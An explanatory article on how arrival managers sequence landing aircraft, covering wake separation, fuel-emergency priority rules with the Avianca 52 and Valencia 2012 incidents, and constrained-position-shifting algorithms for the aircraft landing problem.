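# How automated air traffic systems decide which aircraft lands first and which one waits

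## How arriving aircraft are put in order

Arrival sequencing is the part of air traffic control that decides the order and times at which aircraft land at a busy airport. Controllers can do it by arranging paper strips on a board. At large airports, they usually have the help of a sequencing model, which is software that proposes the order and times at which aircraft use a runway. An arrival manager is the operational system that calculates such a sequence and shows it to controllers.

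If two mid-sized jets flying in from different directions would both reach the same runway at about 11:00, one has to wait. The second to land must stay far enough behind the first to avoid the turbulence trailing from its wings. This minimum gap, called wake separation, depends on the size of both aircraft. *Design Principles and Algorithms for Air Traffic Arrival Scheduling* (Erzberger and Itoh, 2014) gives 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) as an example US figure for this pair, a distance that an aircraft on approach at 130 knots covers in 69 seconds. If the first jet lands at 11:00:00, the second cannot land before 11:01:09. If the second was on course to arrive at 11:00:20, it must lose 49 seconds. It can slow down, fly a longer path, or go into holding, which usually means flying a repeated oval until its turn comes.

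A 49-second delay matters little to anyone on board, but the next aircraft has to wait behind the delayed one, and the one after that has to wait for both. Erzberger and Itoh simulated 90-minute rushes of 54 aircraft onto a single runway, slightly more than it could sustain. The average delay was 280 seconds, even when every aircraft kept exactly to its schedule.

### Who decides what

Hours before the two jets near the airport, flow managers match traffic to capacity, mostly by delaying departures or changing routes. According to *Traffic Flow Management*, from the pilots' association AOPA, this work is done in the United States by traffic management units at the regional en route centers and by a national command center, all part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They use ground stops, ground delay programs and reroutes. If an airport can land 36 aircraft in an hour and 45 are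 due, flow managers keep some of them on the ground at their departure airports. They do not pick which of two airborne jets lands first. SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool for flow management, does not make that choice either. The FAA has now taken SMART nationwide (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*).

Arrival sequencing sets the landing order during roughly the last 40 minutes of flight, or longer where the system reaches further out. Software called the arrival manager calculates the order, and a person runs the software. In Europe that person is usually a dedicated supervisor, according to *Arrival Manager Implementation Guidelines and Lessons Learned* (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010), a guide written for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The supervisor sets the landing rate, deals with runway closures and can swap aircraft in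 the sequence.

The controller talking to the pilots turns the schedule into instructions and remains responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures* requires controllers to meet the scheduled times to within one minute, but the schedule does not take priority over keeping aircraft apart. A controller who cannot do both lets the aircraft miss its scheduled time and coordinates with colleagues.

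The American arrival manager is called Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM), but its core function is arrival sequencing. The FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* defines that function as scheduling the aircraft in a stream to reach a set point at set times. There is some overlap with flow management, because traffic managers also use TBFM to work out when certain flights may take off, so that a short flight to the busy airport has a place in the arrival queue before it leaves the ground.

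### One cycle of an arrival manager

NASA designed the scheduler inside TBFM's predecessor, the Traffic Management Advisor. Heinz Erzberger first published the design in 1995, and his revision with Eri Itoh describes it step by step. European arrival managers follow broadly the same cycle.

The design divides the airspace around an airport into an outer part, controlled by an en route center, and an inner part, controlled by a terminal facility. The inner part is roughly a circle with a radius of about 35 nautical miles. When traffic is heavy, arrivals enter it through a few points on its edge called meter gates. Each aircraft therefore needs two scheduled times, one at its gate and one at the runway.

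At the start of the cycle, software predicts when each aircraft would reach the runway if nothing delayed it. It calculates this estimated time of arrival (ETA) from the flight plan, the radar track, the wind and a model of how that type of aircraft flies.

If the airport has several landing runways, the scheduler then generally takes the aircraft in turn and assigns each the runway on which it can land earliest, counting the queue already there. At hub airports, traffic tends to arrive in rushes from one or two directions, so choosing the runway with the shortest flying time from each aircraft's gate would send a whole rush to one runway while another had room.

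Next come the order, normally first-come first-served (FCFS), meaning by ETA, and the scheduled time of arrival (STA), the landing time that the sequencing model assigns. For each aircraft on a given runway the calculation is short:

STA = the later of (its own earliest possible landing time) and (the STA of the aircraft ahead + the minimum gap)

Applied to four mid-sized jets on one runway, with the 69-second gap from above, it gives this:

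| Aircraft | ETA | STA | Time to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11:00:00 | 11:00:00 | none |
| B | 11:00:20 | 11:01:09 | 49 seconds |
| C | 11:01:00 | 11:02:18 | 78 seconds |
| D | 11:05:00 | 11:05:00 | none |

Aircraft C would have been only 40 seconds behind B, and its delay is larger than B's because it includes B's. Erzberger and Itoh call this a delay ripple. It continues back through the queue until a gap is wide enough to absorb it, which here is the gap in front of D. The scheduler also schedules landings around any period when a traffic manager has blocked the runway.

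Terminal controllers can delay aircraft only by a limited amount before their small area of airspace becomes congested. The scheduler therefore limits how much of each aircraft's delay occurs there and moves the rest upstream, which determines when the aircraft should cross its gate.

The ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, describes the basic European version, which shows the controller a "time to lose" or "time to gain" for each flight. The controller chooses how to achieve it, using turns, speed changes, a longer path or holding. Some systems also suggest a speed. NASA's scheduler keeps revising the gate times every 10 to 15 seconds as new predictions come in, until the aircraft reaches the point where its place freezes.

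### First come, first served

Controllers used first-come, first-served (FCFS) order before it was written into software. Vandevenne and Lippert (1994), in *Evaluation of Runway-Assignment and Aircraft-Sequencing Algorithms in Terminal Area Automation*, called it the most common landing order that controllers used. Erzberger and Itoh argue for building on it because it often satisfies efficiency, fairness and controllers' preferences at the same time. It also suits a computer that has only seconds to produce a schedule, because it needs a single pass through the list. In 1995, computers could not search for the best possible order under all the real constraints in real time.

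Computers are faster now, and other algorithms can move aircraft out of first-come, first-served (FCFS) order to save time. Erzberger and Itoh wrote in 2014 that two decades of such work had shown "minimal improvements" once air traffic control's constraints were taken into account. They gave no figure for this, and Erzberger was assessing alternatives to a scheduler he had designed.

Under this rule, which aircraft counts as "first" depends on where one measures it. Suppose two jets approach the western gate ten seconds apart, and a third approaches the eastern gate. All three need 15 minutes from gate to runway. Going by ETA alone, the western pair would land at 11:00:00 and 11:00:10 and the eastern jet at 11:00:30, so the eastern jet is third. But aircraft in the same stream must cross a gate at least five nautical miles apart, which takes a minute at 300 knots. The second western jet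 therefore cannot cross its gate until a minute after the first, and cannot reach the runway before 11:01:00. When the order is based on times that include this gate spacing, the eastern jet is second.

NASA's basic method uses the second approach, ordering aircraft by the times they could achieve after spacing at the gates. In simulation and analysis, this made the schedule fairer overall and slightly more efficient.

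The operational Traffic Management Advisor built the order one aircraft at a time. Before choosing the next, it also accounted for the delay that the previous aircraft through the same gate had to absorb before reaching the gate. An aircraft following a delayed one through a crowded gate was therefore treated as arriving later, and could lose its place to one from a quiet gate. Two flights with the same ETA could be treated differently because of the direction they came from, although the rule was still called first-come first-served. Erzberger and Itoh found that this method moved aircraft from the quieter gates forward, and they concede that it may look less fair than the basic method. It also produced slightly lower average delays.

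European systems leave more of the sequencing rules to local choice. Hasevoets and Conroy report that these systems generally sequence aircraft first come, first served, but that a provider may also apply other principles, such as spreading delay among flights or grouping aircraft by wake category.

Apart from emergencies, which controllers handle outside the normal order, an arrival sequence of this kind ranks aircraft by when they can reach the runway, rather than by need, as a hospital ranks patients. The NASA scheduler works from flight times, aircraft types, spacing rules and runway availability. These inputs don't include how much fuel a particular aircraft has left or how many of its passengers are about to miss a connection, so a jet full of people with tight connections waits behind a half-empty one that is due 20 seconds earlier.

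### Why the order freezes

NASA's design fixes an aircraft's place in the landing order and its runway, typically when it is 15 to 20 minutes from its meter gate. Vandevenne and Lippert put this freeze at about 35 minutes before landing for the same family of tools. The system accepted aircraft for scheduling only about 45 minutes before landing, so the software had about ten minutes to rearrange them.

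One practical reason is that controllers need time and airspace to make an aircraft arrive on schedule. Once a pilot has been cleared to descend, changing the arrival time means the controller has to replace earlier instructions, which is more work for both. Pilots would find it very hard to fly a sequence that the system kept improving until the last minute.

Freezing the order much earlier would make it less reliable, because errors in the ETA grow roughly in proportion to the flying time left. An order that looks best an hour out rests on predictions that will turn out wrong. The freeze also reduces the computing needed, because only the aircraft close to the freeze point need a decision now. Erzberger and Itoh reckon that a scheduler can limit its search to fewer than five aircraft at a time without losing much efficiency.

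Some European providers want the landing order to be stable when aircraft are still far from the airport, while others let the software adjust it until late in the approach. Kristian Pjaaten, who led the arrival manager project at the Norwegian provider Avinor, told Hasevoets and Conroy that controllers would like a tool that is strict and stable when traffic builds up and flexible the rest of the time.

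A frozen order can still change. A flight from a nearby airport may already be inside the freeze point when it takes off. NASA's scheduler gives such a flight the earliest landing time that doesn't change any frozen times, and pushes back aircraft further out whose times are not yet frozen. If a runway closes unexpectedly, some or all of the frozen times may have to change. In TBFM, a traffic manager can recalculate them (FAA staff also call this "rippling") but must first coordinate with the affected facilities.

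### What the FAA and European providers run now

The Traffic Management Advisor was one of several tools for arrival controllers developed in a joint NASA and FAA programme. After trials at Denver and Dallas/Fort Worth, the FAA chose it for further development and began a decade-long project to deploy it at all its en route centers and large terminal facilities. Its replacement, TBFM, was in all 20 en route centers by August 2013, according to International Airport Review's *NextGen time-based metering tool initially deployed* (2013).

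By 2016, the US transport department's inspector general had concluded that the FAA had not implemented TBFM effectively and that the system was not meeting controllers' needs, partly for lack of training and coordination, according to a summary in *Audit Reports*. Current FAA policy requires facilities to use TBFM as far as feasible instead of the older "miles-in-trail" method, which sets a fixed distance between successive aircraft. A facility that cannot use TBFM must tell the command center why. The FAA order that sets this policy describes what TBFM does but does not give its algorithm, so it does not establish how closely today's software follows the rules that Erzberger and Itoh described.

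Europe has no single system. In 2010 Hasevoets and Conroy catalogued six products, including MAESTRO, OSYRIS and the 4D Planner, which Germany's air traffic provider developed with the national aerospace centre. Controllers treated the arrival manager as essential at some airports, while at others it ran in the background and hardly anyone used it. Several of the 25 busiest airports had none. Adoption of even the basic tool has been slow. The ATM Master Plan's *ESSIP objectives*, an undated progress list, lists it as complete in 24 of 35 cases, against an original deadline of 2019.

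Providers are now trying to start ordering arrivals earlier. European Union rules require the 20 busiest airports to extend arrival management to 180 nautical miles, about 45 minutes of flight, so that aircraft lose time by slowing down in the cruise and spend less time holding near the airport. The ATM Master Plan's *Arrival Management Extended to En-route Airspace* (2022) gave a target date of the end of 2024. Seven of the 20 airports had met the requirement in the 2024 monitoring round, according to the SESAR Deployment Manager (2025), which coordinates the roll-out.

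Putting arrivals in order requires cooperation between countries as well as software. A flight within 180 nautical miles of Amsterdam or Zurich may well be under the control of another country, whose controllers must agree to slow it down for an airport they do not serve. The SESAR Deployment Manager's *XMAN cross centre arrival management* describes a joint project to address this by seven air traffic control providers, including those of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. For London, the manufacturer Frequentis' *AMAN product brief* (2023) advertises a longer horizon of 550 nautical miles.

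## Separation, emergencies and fuel reserves as fixed limits

Designers of a sequencing model must first decide which rules it may never break. The model scores each possible landing order using a formula called the objective function, which might measure total delay in seconds, and picks the order with the lowest score. A rule can be included as a penalty, which the model adds to the score of any order that breaks the rule, or as a hard constraint, which makes the model discard any such order before it compares scores.

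The difference shows up in long queues. Suppose a small aircraft must land at least 196 seconds behind a very large one, and the designer has set a penalty of 1,000 seconds for a shorter gap. Cutting the gap by 60 seconds lets the small aircraft and everything queuing behind it land 60 seconds sooner. If that is ten aircraft, the saving is 600 seconds and the gap stays. If it is twenty, the saving is 1,200 seconds, and the "best" order now sends a small aircraft into dangerous turbulence. Breaking the rule pays whenever

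number of aircraft that gain × seconds each one gains > penalty

With a penalty of 10,000 seconds, it would take 167 aircraft saving 60 seconds each to outweigh it, and no queue is that long. But if the airport later counts delay per passenger, 20 aircraft with 100 passengers each would save 120,000 passenger-seconds, and the unchanged penalty would be too small again. A penalty larger than the other terms in the objective function could ever add up to would work as well as a hard constraint, but someone would have to check it again after every change to the function.

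Hard constraints can leave no permitted landing order. Wake separation alone never causes this, because it only sets an earliest landing time for each aircraft, and the model can always make an aircraft wait. The problem can arise when a fuel limit also sets a latest landing time. For example, two jets that must both land within the next minute but need 69 seconds between them have no permitted sequence. The software should then alert the controller rather than relax a limit without notice.

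### The gap behind each aircraft

A wing in flight leaves two spinning columns of air behind it. Heavier aircraft leave stronger ones, and lighter aircraft are easier to roll over, so the required gap between two aircraft depends on which one is in front.

The traditional US classes are based on maximum take-off weight. Heavy means 300,000 pounds (136 tonnes) or more, small means 41,000 pounds (19 tonnes) or less, and large covers everything in between, including the mid-sized jets in the earlier examples. Controllers apply the gaps as distances, which the table converts to seconds using rounded approach speeds of 150 knots for a heavy follower, 130 for a large one and 110 for a small one.

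| Aircraft in front | Heavy behind | Large behind | Small behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 96 s (4 nautical miles) | 138 s (5) | 196 s (6) |
| Large | 60 s (2.5) | 69 s (2.5) | 131 s (4) |
| Small | 60 s (2.5) | 69 s (2.5) | 82 s (2.5) |

The 2.5-mile entries are the closest spacing that US controllers may use on final approach, even when wake turbulence would allow less. A small aircraft needs 196 seconds of separation behind a heavy one, but a heavy aircraft behind a small one needs only 60. Most sequencing algorithms are designed to exploit this difference of more than two minutes.

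These figures are simplified. A heavy jet flies the approach faster than a large jet, so the gap between them widens as they descend. If the five-mile separation is required by the time the heavy jet is five miles from the runway, the large jet lands 157 seconds after it instead of 138.

Newer rules have made the table bigger and less fixed. The FAA and EUROCONTROL have introduced schemes with six or more categories, based on wingspan as well as weight. Some pairs can now fly closer together than the old classes allowed, while others need more room. Time-based rules, which London Heathrow has used since 2015, account for wind. At 130 knots through the air, an aircraft takes 138 seconds to cover five miles on a calm day but 164 seconds into a 20-knot headwind, so fewer aircraft can land in a headwind if the gap is fixed in miles. Heathrow's controllers instead keep the time roughly constant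 and let the distance shrink. The model's designer must therefore treat the gaps as data that may differ by airport and by the hour, but the model still may not break them, whatever the saving.

### Who may jump the queue

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, lists the exceptions to the normal landing order in its manual Doc 4444. An aircraft has priority if its crew expects to be forced to land for a safety reason, such as engine failure or shortage of fuel. So do hospital aircraft, aircraft carrying someone in urgent need of medical care, search and rescue aircraft, and any others that the national authority chooses.

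American controllers work from FAA Order JO 7110.65. Its second chapter, FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* (2024), requires them to serve aircraft first come, first served "as circumstances permit", but an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all other traffic. Civil air ambulances get priority when the pilot says "MEDEVAC" on the radio. The order also covers search and rescue and presidential aircraft. Some of its exceptions are unrelated to danger, such as the one for flights that bring home fallen members of the US military, described in FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2018).

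Only an aircraft in distress has priority over all others. "Priority handling" for an ambulance flight leaves the controller some judgement about how far forward to move it, so a designer who made every entry on the list an absolute rule would go beyond the text. The first aircraft to arrive may also not land first for ordinary reasons. *First Come, First Served*, an article in FLYING magazine, mentions aircraft speed, route, weather and the departure times that flow managers assign.

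The ambulance rule and the distress rule usually take effect when a pilot says a particular word to a controller. The sequencing model does not receive this as input, so someone has to enter the change or work around the software.

### Final reserve, "minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel"

The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Response to Channel 4 Dispatches Programme, 12th Aug 2013* (2013) sets out the European fuel rules of the time. An airliner needed fuel for taxiing and for the trip, normally at least 5% of the trip fuel for contingencies, and enough to reach an alternate airport if the rules required one. It also needed a final reserve, which for a jet is 30 minutes of flying. The captain could add more fuel.

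Final reserve fuel must still be on board at landing, and nobody may plan to use it. An aircraft in a long arrival queue burns its extra and contingency fuel first. If it keeps waiting, it starts burning the fuel for reaching its alternate airport, and it can then no longer divert there without using its final reserve.

Pilots have two standard calls to tell controllers that they are low on fuel. "Minimum fuel" means the crew has committed to one airport and any change to its clearance may result in landing with less than final reserve. AeroInside's *Transavia B737 at Barcelona on Apr 17th 2016, fuel emergency* quotes the definition, which adds that this "is not an emergency situation" but a sign that one is possible with more delay. "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel" means the crew calculates it will land with less than final reserve even at the nearest safe airport. That is an emergency, and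 the captain must declare it under the ICAO standard in force since late 2012.

Only a Mayday call gives an aircraft priority, partly because crews would have an incentive to declare "minimum fuel" early if that also moved them forward. Airlines that loaded less fuel would then get better places in the landing order than those that loaded more. Spanish investigators had this worry when they asked ICAO to keep "minimum fuel" from becoming a routine call.

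The lesser call, "minimum fuel", is still useful as a warning. In the Transavia case, it applied from the moment the controller passed on a report of a 20-knot tailwind, which was too strong for landing. If the crew had declared it then, controllers would have known about the fuel situation four minutes before the aircraft broke off its landing and climbed away (a go-around).

### Avianca 52

On 25 January 1990 an Avianca Boeing 707 from Medellín ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island while trying to reach New York's Kennedy airport. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

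The weather in New York was bad, and controllers put the flight into holding three times, for 19, 29 and 29 minutes. The flight was scheduled to take 4 hours 40 minutes, and the flight plan called for 6 hours 8 minutes of fuel. The aircraft crashed 6 hours 26 minutes after take-off.

The crew said nothing about fuel during the first two holds. During the third, a controller changed the expected end of the wait to 21:05, the third estimate the crew had received. The first officer answered, "I think we need priority". When asked how long they could hold and what their alternate airport was, he said they could hold for about five minutes. The alternate had been Boston, he said, but they could no longer get there because "we run out of fuel now".

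A second controller, who was assisting, had already picked up the phone to the next facility and did not hear that last sentence. He told the controller there that the flight could hold for only five more minutes, and that controller agreed to take it. Both controllers at the first facility thought that the crew had asked to leave the hold within five minutes, for Kennedy or Boston, and that they had now granted the request. Controllers at the next facility did not know of any fuel problem. They handled the flight routinely, which included turning it through a full circle to make room for other traffic.

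Meanwhile, the flight engineer said in the cockpit that "they are giving us priority". The captain abandoned the first approach at 21:23 after wind upset it. He told the first officer to say they were in an emergency, but the first officer told the tower that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". A controller proposed taking the aircraft 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine "with you and your fuel". The first officer replied, "I guess so," and the engines began to fail six minutes later.

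Controllers told investigators that they would have responded at once to "Mayday", "Pan" or "emergency". They would have done their best for a flight that asked for "priority", but they were not required to do anything specific. Boeing's bulletins, however, told crews very low on fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had come away from Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers.

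The NTSB primarily blamed the crew for failing to manage the fuel properly and not declaring an emergency. It judged that the controllers had acted properly given what they had heard. It listed inadequate flow management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing causes.

Controllers can also fail to understand a standard urgency call. AeroInside's *Ryanair B738 at Alicante and Valencia on May 14th 2010, fuel emergency* (2013), drawing on the Spanish investigation, describes a Ryanair crew who diverted from Alicante to Valencia in May 2010. They had reached Alicante with enough fuel to spend 12 minutes there before diverting, but 22 minutes passed between their first and second approaches. On the way to Valencia they called "Pan Pan", the international urgency signal, one level below Mayday. The Valencia controllers did not understand it and joked about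 it. The crew later declared a Mayday and landed with less than their final reserve fuel. The investigators thought they should have declared it when they left Alicante.

### Valencia, 26 July 2012

Two years later thunderstorms around Madrid sent twelve flights towards Valencia. Four of them declared fuel emergencies, three from Ryanair and one from LAN Chile, and two of those four landed with less than final reserve. Ryanair (2012) published figures for its own flights in a presentation defending its fuel policy:

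| Flight | Held near Madrid | Fuel at landing | Required final reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR2054 | 7 minutes | 1,029 kg | 1,104 kg |
| FR5998 | 23 minutes | 1,160 kg | 1,119 kg |
| FR5389 | 22 minutes | 1,228 kg | 1,090 kg |

The flight that landed with less than its reserve fuel had spent the least time holding. According to AIN's *Ireland Clears Ryanair after Unsafe Fueling Probe* (2012), a summary of the Irish regulator's report, lightning struck FR2054 on its approach to Madrid and the crew broke off the landing. Controllers then sent it west around the weather, which added about 50 nautical miles at low altitude. A model that used holding time as a proxy for low fuel would have ranked these three flights wrongly.

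At Valencia the captain thought the controller was overwhelmed by the other diverted flights. He declared an emergency when the controller tried to put him into another hold. The controller cleared him to the airport immediately, but turned the aircraft in while it was still too high, so it had to fly further to lose height.

The official verdicts were mild. The Irish Aviation Authority said that all three Ryanair aircraft had carried more fuel than their flight plans required and that the outcome showed the system had worked. It added that another airline's A340, landing the same day in the same conditions, had lost an engine to fuel starvation. Spanish investigators covered the events inside their report on the 2010 incident, which two controllers' organisations, USCA and APROCTA (2013), called a serious mistake. The organisations described the day as one of commercial aviation's gravest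 incidents in recent years. Both sides were in dispute with others over Ryanair at the time, or had their own conduct to defend.

The Spanish report quoted in Travel Weekly's *Ryanair probe prompts call for aircraft fuel levels review* found that if several aircraft arrive at one airport with minimum fuel, several may declare emergencies at the same time. Even if every crew follows the rules exactly, there can be more emergencies than one controller can comfortably handle.

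### Fuel the model cannot see

To a model that works from ETAs, Avianca 52 in its third hold would have looked like any other 707 in the queue. The missing information is the latest time at which an aircraft can land with its final reserve intact:

latest landing time = now + (fuel on board − final reserve) ÷ fuel burned per minute

By Ryanair's figures, FR2054 needed 1,104 kg of fuel for 30 minutes, or about 37 kg a minute. A similar jet with 1,900 kg on board could therefore fly for just under 22 minutes before it reached its reserve. A scheduled time of arrival (STA) 25 minutes away would create an emergency, but a model without the fuel figure would have no constraint to rule it out.

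The fuel limit needs a margin. Avianca 52 would have landed safely if its first approach had worked, so a careful designer would leave enough fuel for a second one. The margin also has to cover gauge error, for which Boeing allowed 2,700 pounds when it set a minimum landing fuel quantity for the 707.

It is unclear whether any arrival manager in service receives data on how much fuel each aircraft has left. NASA's published scheduler does not. Pilots enter their fuel endurance in the flight plan before take-off, mainly for search and rescue. The current figure tends to go to the airline. On the night of the Avianca crash, other crews waiting for Kennedy reported their fuel to their companies' dispatchers, who worked out with them when each flight would have to divert. In all the cases above, controllers depended on crews to tell them about their fuel by radio.

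Long delays still cause fuel emergencies. In August 2023, a Boeing 737 from Glasgow met bad weather and long delays on its way to Palma de Mallorca. The case summary *B738, vicinity Palma de Mallorca, Spain, 2023* reports that the crew had taken extra fuel but declared a fuel Mayday after several errors by overloaded controllers. The aircraft landed with 39 kg less than its final reserve, according to *Serious incident to the Boeing 737 registered G-DRTW operated by Jet2.com*, a notice from the French investigation bureau, BEA.

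A fuel feed would let the software warn a controller before the crew had to call. Low fuel alone should not move an aircraft up the landing order, for the same reason that a "minimum fuel" declaration does not. The feed could not replace the crew's declaration either, because weather and failed approaches can use up a fuel margin within minutes. In October 2025, a Ryanair flight reached Manchester with about six minutes of fuel left after three failed landing attempts in Scotland, according to AVweb's *Ryanair Flight Lands With Six Minutes of Fuel Remaining*.

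Once a crew declares an emergency, the controller has to act without waiting for the software. The model should then give that aircraft the earliest landing time it can achieve, allowing for the height it still has to lose, and rebuild the sequence around it, including any places that were already frozen. The wake gap in front of the aircraft still applies, because an emergency doesn't weaken the turbulence from a heavy jet ahead. Inserting the aircraft at the head of an unbroken queue of mid-sized jets delays each of them by about 69 seconds.

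## Calculating a landing order

Once the designer has set the limits, the model has to find the best landing order within them. Researchers call this the aircraft landing problem. It is hard to solve because 20 aircraft can land in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders every second would need 77 years to check them all.

### The problem in symbols

The model chooses a scheduled time of arrival (STA) for each aircraft i, written t(i) here. Each aircraft has a time window, which runs from the earliest time it could land, a(i), to the latest, b(i):

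a(i) ≤ t(i) ≤ b(i)

An aircraft's earliest landing time depends on how much it can speed up. Its latest landing time may depend on how much fuel it has, or on how long controllers have room to delay it.

S(i,j) stands for the minimum gap in seconds when aircraft j lands behind aircraft i. It usually differs from S(j,i). For every pair, one of two conditions must hold:

either t(j) ≥ t(i) + S(i,j), or t(i) ≥ t(j) + S(j,i)

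This either-or constraint makes the problem hard. Suppose two mid-sized jets must land at least 69 seconds apart. Either one can land at 0 seconds and the other at 69, but halfway between those two schedules both land at 34.5 seconds, which breaks the separation rule. The model therefore can't get from one order to the other by adjusting the times a little at a time. General-purpose solvers give each pair of aircraft a variable that is 1 if the first of the pair lands before the second and 0 otherwise, so 20 aircraft need 190 variables. *Scheduling Aircraft Landings under Constrained Position Shifting* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

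The STA formula from the first section gives the landing times for any given order. If the runway handles only landings, each aircraft needs to be checked only against the one directly ahead.

Checking only the gaps between consecutive aircraft fails when take-offs share the runway. Balakrishnan and Chandran (2010), in *Algorithms for Scheduling Runway Operations Under Constrained Position Shifting*, use a gap of 157 seconds between a heavy jet's landing and a large jet's landing after it. A take-off may follow the heavy jet after 75 seconds, and a landing may follow the take-off after another 60. With a take-off between the two landings, a model that checked only consecutive aircraft would let the large jet land 135 seconds after the heavy jet, which is 22 seconds too soon.

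### Choosing what to minimise

An aircraft's delay, d(i), is its STA minus its estimated time of arrival (ETA), or zero if it lands early. The objective function usually takes one of these forms:

| Objective | What the model minimises |
|---|---|
| Time of last landing | max t(i) |
| Total delay | Σ d(i) |
| Weighted delay | Σ w(i) × d(i) |
| Largest delay | max d(i) |

Researchers call the time of the last landing the makespan. It shows how soon all the aircraft in the queue can land. Weighted delay is each aircraft's wait multiplied by its weight, w(i), which might represent passengers or cost.

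Suppose two heavy jets, H1 and H2, and two large ones, L1 and L2, could all land at time zero. Their first-come, first-served (FCFS) order is H1, L1, H2, L2. Balakrishnan and Chandran give gaps of 96 seconds for a heavy behind a heavy, 157 for a large behind a heavy, 60 for a heavy behind a large and 69 for a large behind a large. The table compares five of the 24 possible orders. In its last column, each second of a heavy jet's delay counts three times, a weighting a designer might choose if heavy jets carried three times as many passengers.

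| Order | Largest position shift | Landing times (seconds) | Total delay | Weighted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 L1 H2 L2 | 0 | 0, 157, 217, 374 | 748 | 1,182 |
| L1 H1 L2 H2 | 1 | 0, 60, 217, 277 | 554 | 1,228 |
| L1 H1 H2 L2 | 1 | 0, 60, 156, 313 | 529 | 961 |
| H1 H2 L1 L2 | 1 | 0, 96, 253, 322 | 671 | 863 |
| L1 L2 H1 H2 | 2 | 0, 69, 129, 225 | 423 | 1,131 |

First-come, first-served (FCFS) order takes 374 seconds because a large jet lands behind a heavy one twice, at 157 seconds each time. If each aircraft can move at most one place, the fastest order is L1 H1 L2 H2, which has only one such gap and finishes at 277 seconds. If aircraft can move two places, both large jets can land first, which removes the remaining 157-second gap. The last aircraft then lands at 225 seconds, which is 149 seconds sooner than under FCFS and the earliest time any order allows.

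H1 pays for this. Under FCFS it would have landed at once, and now it waits 129 seconds.

The best order also depends on the objective. If each aircraft can move at most one place, L1 H1 H2 L2 has a lower total delay than L1 H1 L2 H2, although its last aircraft lands 36 seconds later. If delays to heavy jets count triple, the best of all 24 orders puts both heavies first, the reverse of the order that lands all four aircraft soonest.

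### Limiting how far an aircraft can move

In 1976 Roger Dear, at MIT, proposed that no aircraft should land more than a few places from its first-come, first-served (FCFS) position. Researchers call this constrained position shifting. If the limit, k, is two places, the eighth aircraft in the FCFS order may land anywhere from sixth to tenth. Dear argued that controllers have time for only limited rearranging and that airlines would find larger moves unfair. In practice k is 1, 2 or 3.

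The limit also makes the problem much easier to compute, though researchers took decades to exploit this fully. Dear's method tried every permitted order, which is impractical for more than a few aircraft. In 1980 Harilaos Psaraftis found a faster method, but it treated all aircraft of one type as identical, so it couldn't handle individual time windows. As late as 2004, another researcher conjectured that the computation would grow exponentially once a model included all the real constraints.

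Balakrishnan and Chandran avoided this with dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution in stages and keeps only the best way of reaching each point. Their method goes as follows:

1. List who could land in each place. With k = 1, only aircraft 1 or 2 can land first, only 1, 2 or 3 can land second, and so on.
2. For each place, write down every possible run of aircraft that ends there. A run contains 2k + 1 aircraft, so three when k = 1 and five when k = 2.
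3. Link each run to the runs that could come next. After 1–2–3, the next run is 2–3–4 or 2–3–5. A path through these links from the first place to the last spells out a complete landing order.
4. Delete runs that cannot be part of a complete order or that break a rule. If aircraft 5 is behind aircraft 4 on the same route and may not overtake it, every run with 5 ahead of 4 goes.
5. Move from the first place to the last, calculating the earliest time at which the final aircraft of each run could land. This is the later of its own earliest time and the best time that any preceding run allows, including the gap.

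Each aircraft has at most 2k + 1 possible places in the landing order, so a run needs 2k + 1 aircraft to show whether the same aircraft has been given two places.

Step 5 saves computation. If a fifth aircraft, X, is added to the earlier example, the orders H1 L1 H2 L2 X and L1 H1 H2 L2 X contain the same five aircraft and both end with H2–L2–X. L2 lands at 374 seconds in the first order and at 313 in the second. The remaining aircraft can follow X in the same sequences either way, so the program drops the first order without examining its continuations.

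Each extra aircraft adds one more place, with roughly as many runs as the place before it, so forty aircraft take about twice as much work as twenty. The work grows steeply with k. For n aircraft there are at most n × (2k + 1)^(2k + 2) links, which for 50 aircraft is 4,050 when k = 1 and 288 million when k = 3. Deleting useless runs reduces the second figure to about 4 million. On a 2 GHz personal computer, the program ordered 50 aircraft in under 0.001 seconds with k = 1, 0.012 seconds with k = 2 and 0.914 seconds with k = 3. If no permitted order exists, the calculation returns an infinite finishing time, which the software can turn into an alert.

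Other objectives take more computation. To minimise the largest delay, the program picks a limit, checks whether any order keeps every aircraft's delay within it, and then tries a tighter or looser one. Minimising weighted delay is harder, because the path to a given run with the least weighted delay may not be the one that reaches it earliest. The program therefore has to keep a separate copy of the network for each possible landing time, in steps of about five seconds.

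### How much reordering gains

Balakrishnan and Chandran tested the method on simulated traffic into Denver, with all arrivals from the north using one runway. They generated 100 random streams for each combination of settings. At 40 arrivals an hour, reordering shortened the time to land all the aircraft by around 5%, or three minutes in every hour, which is enough for two or three more aircraft to land. The gain was smaller in lighter traffic because they let aircraft land at most one minute before their ETA, so an aircraft further back often couldn't reach an empty slot in time. They set this limit because speeding up more burns too much fuel to be worthwhile.

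Their earlier paper follows a single simulated morning in which 53 aircraft arrived over 90 minutes:

| Movement allowed | Last landing, minutes after 9:00 | Average delay, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (FCFS) | 144.2 | 3.0 |
| One place | 139.9 | 2.0 |
| Two places | 139.1 | 1.9 |
| Three places | 139.1 | 1.8 |

Letting aircraft move by one place gave more than four-fifths of the possible saving. Letting them move by two places made the last landing as early as a general-purpose solver could make it with no position limit. These results come from one random stream, so they can't show that two places are always enough.

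Average delay also fell, even though the program minimised only the time of the last landing. The two usually fall together, but Balakrishnan and Chandran note that one can construct exceptions.

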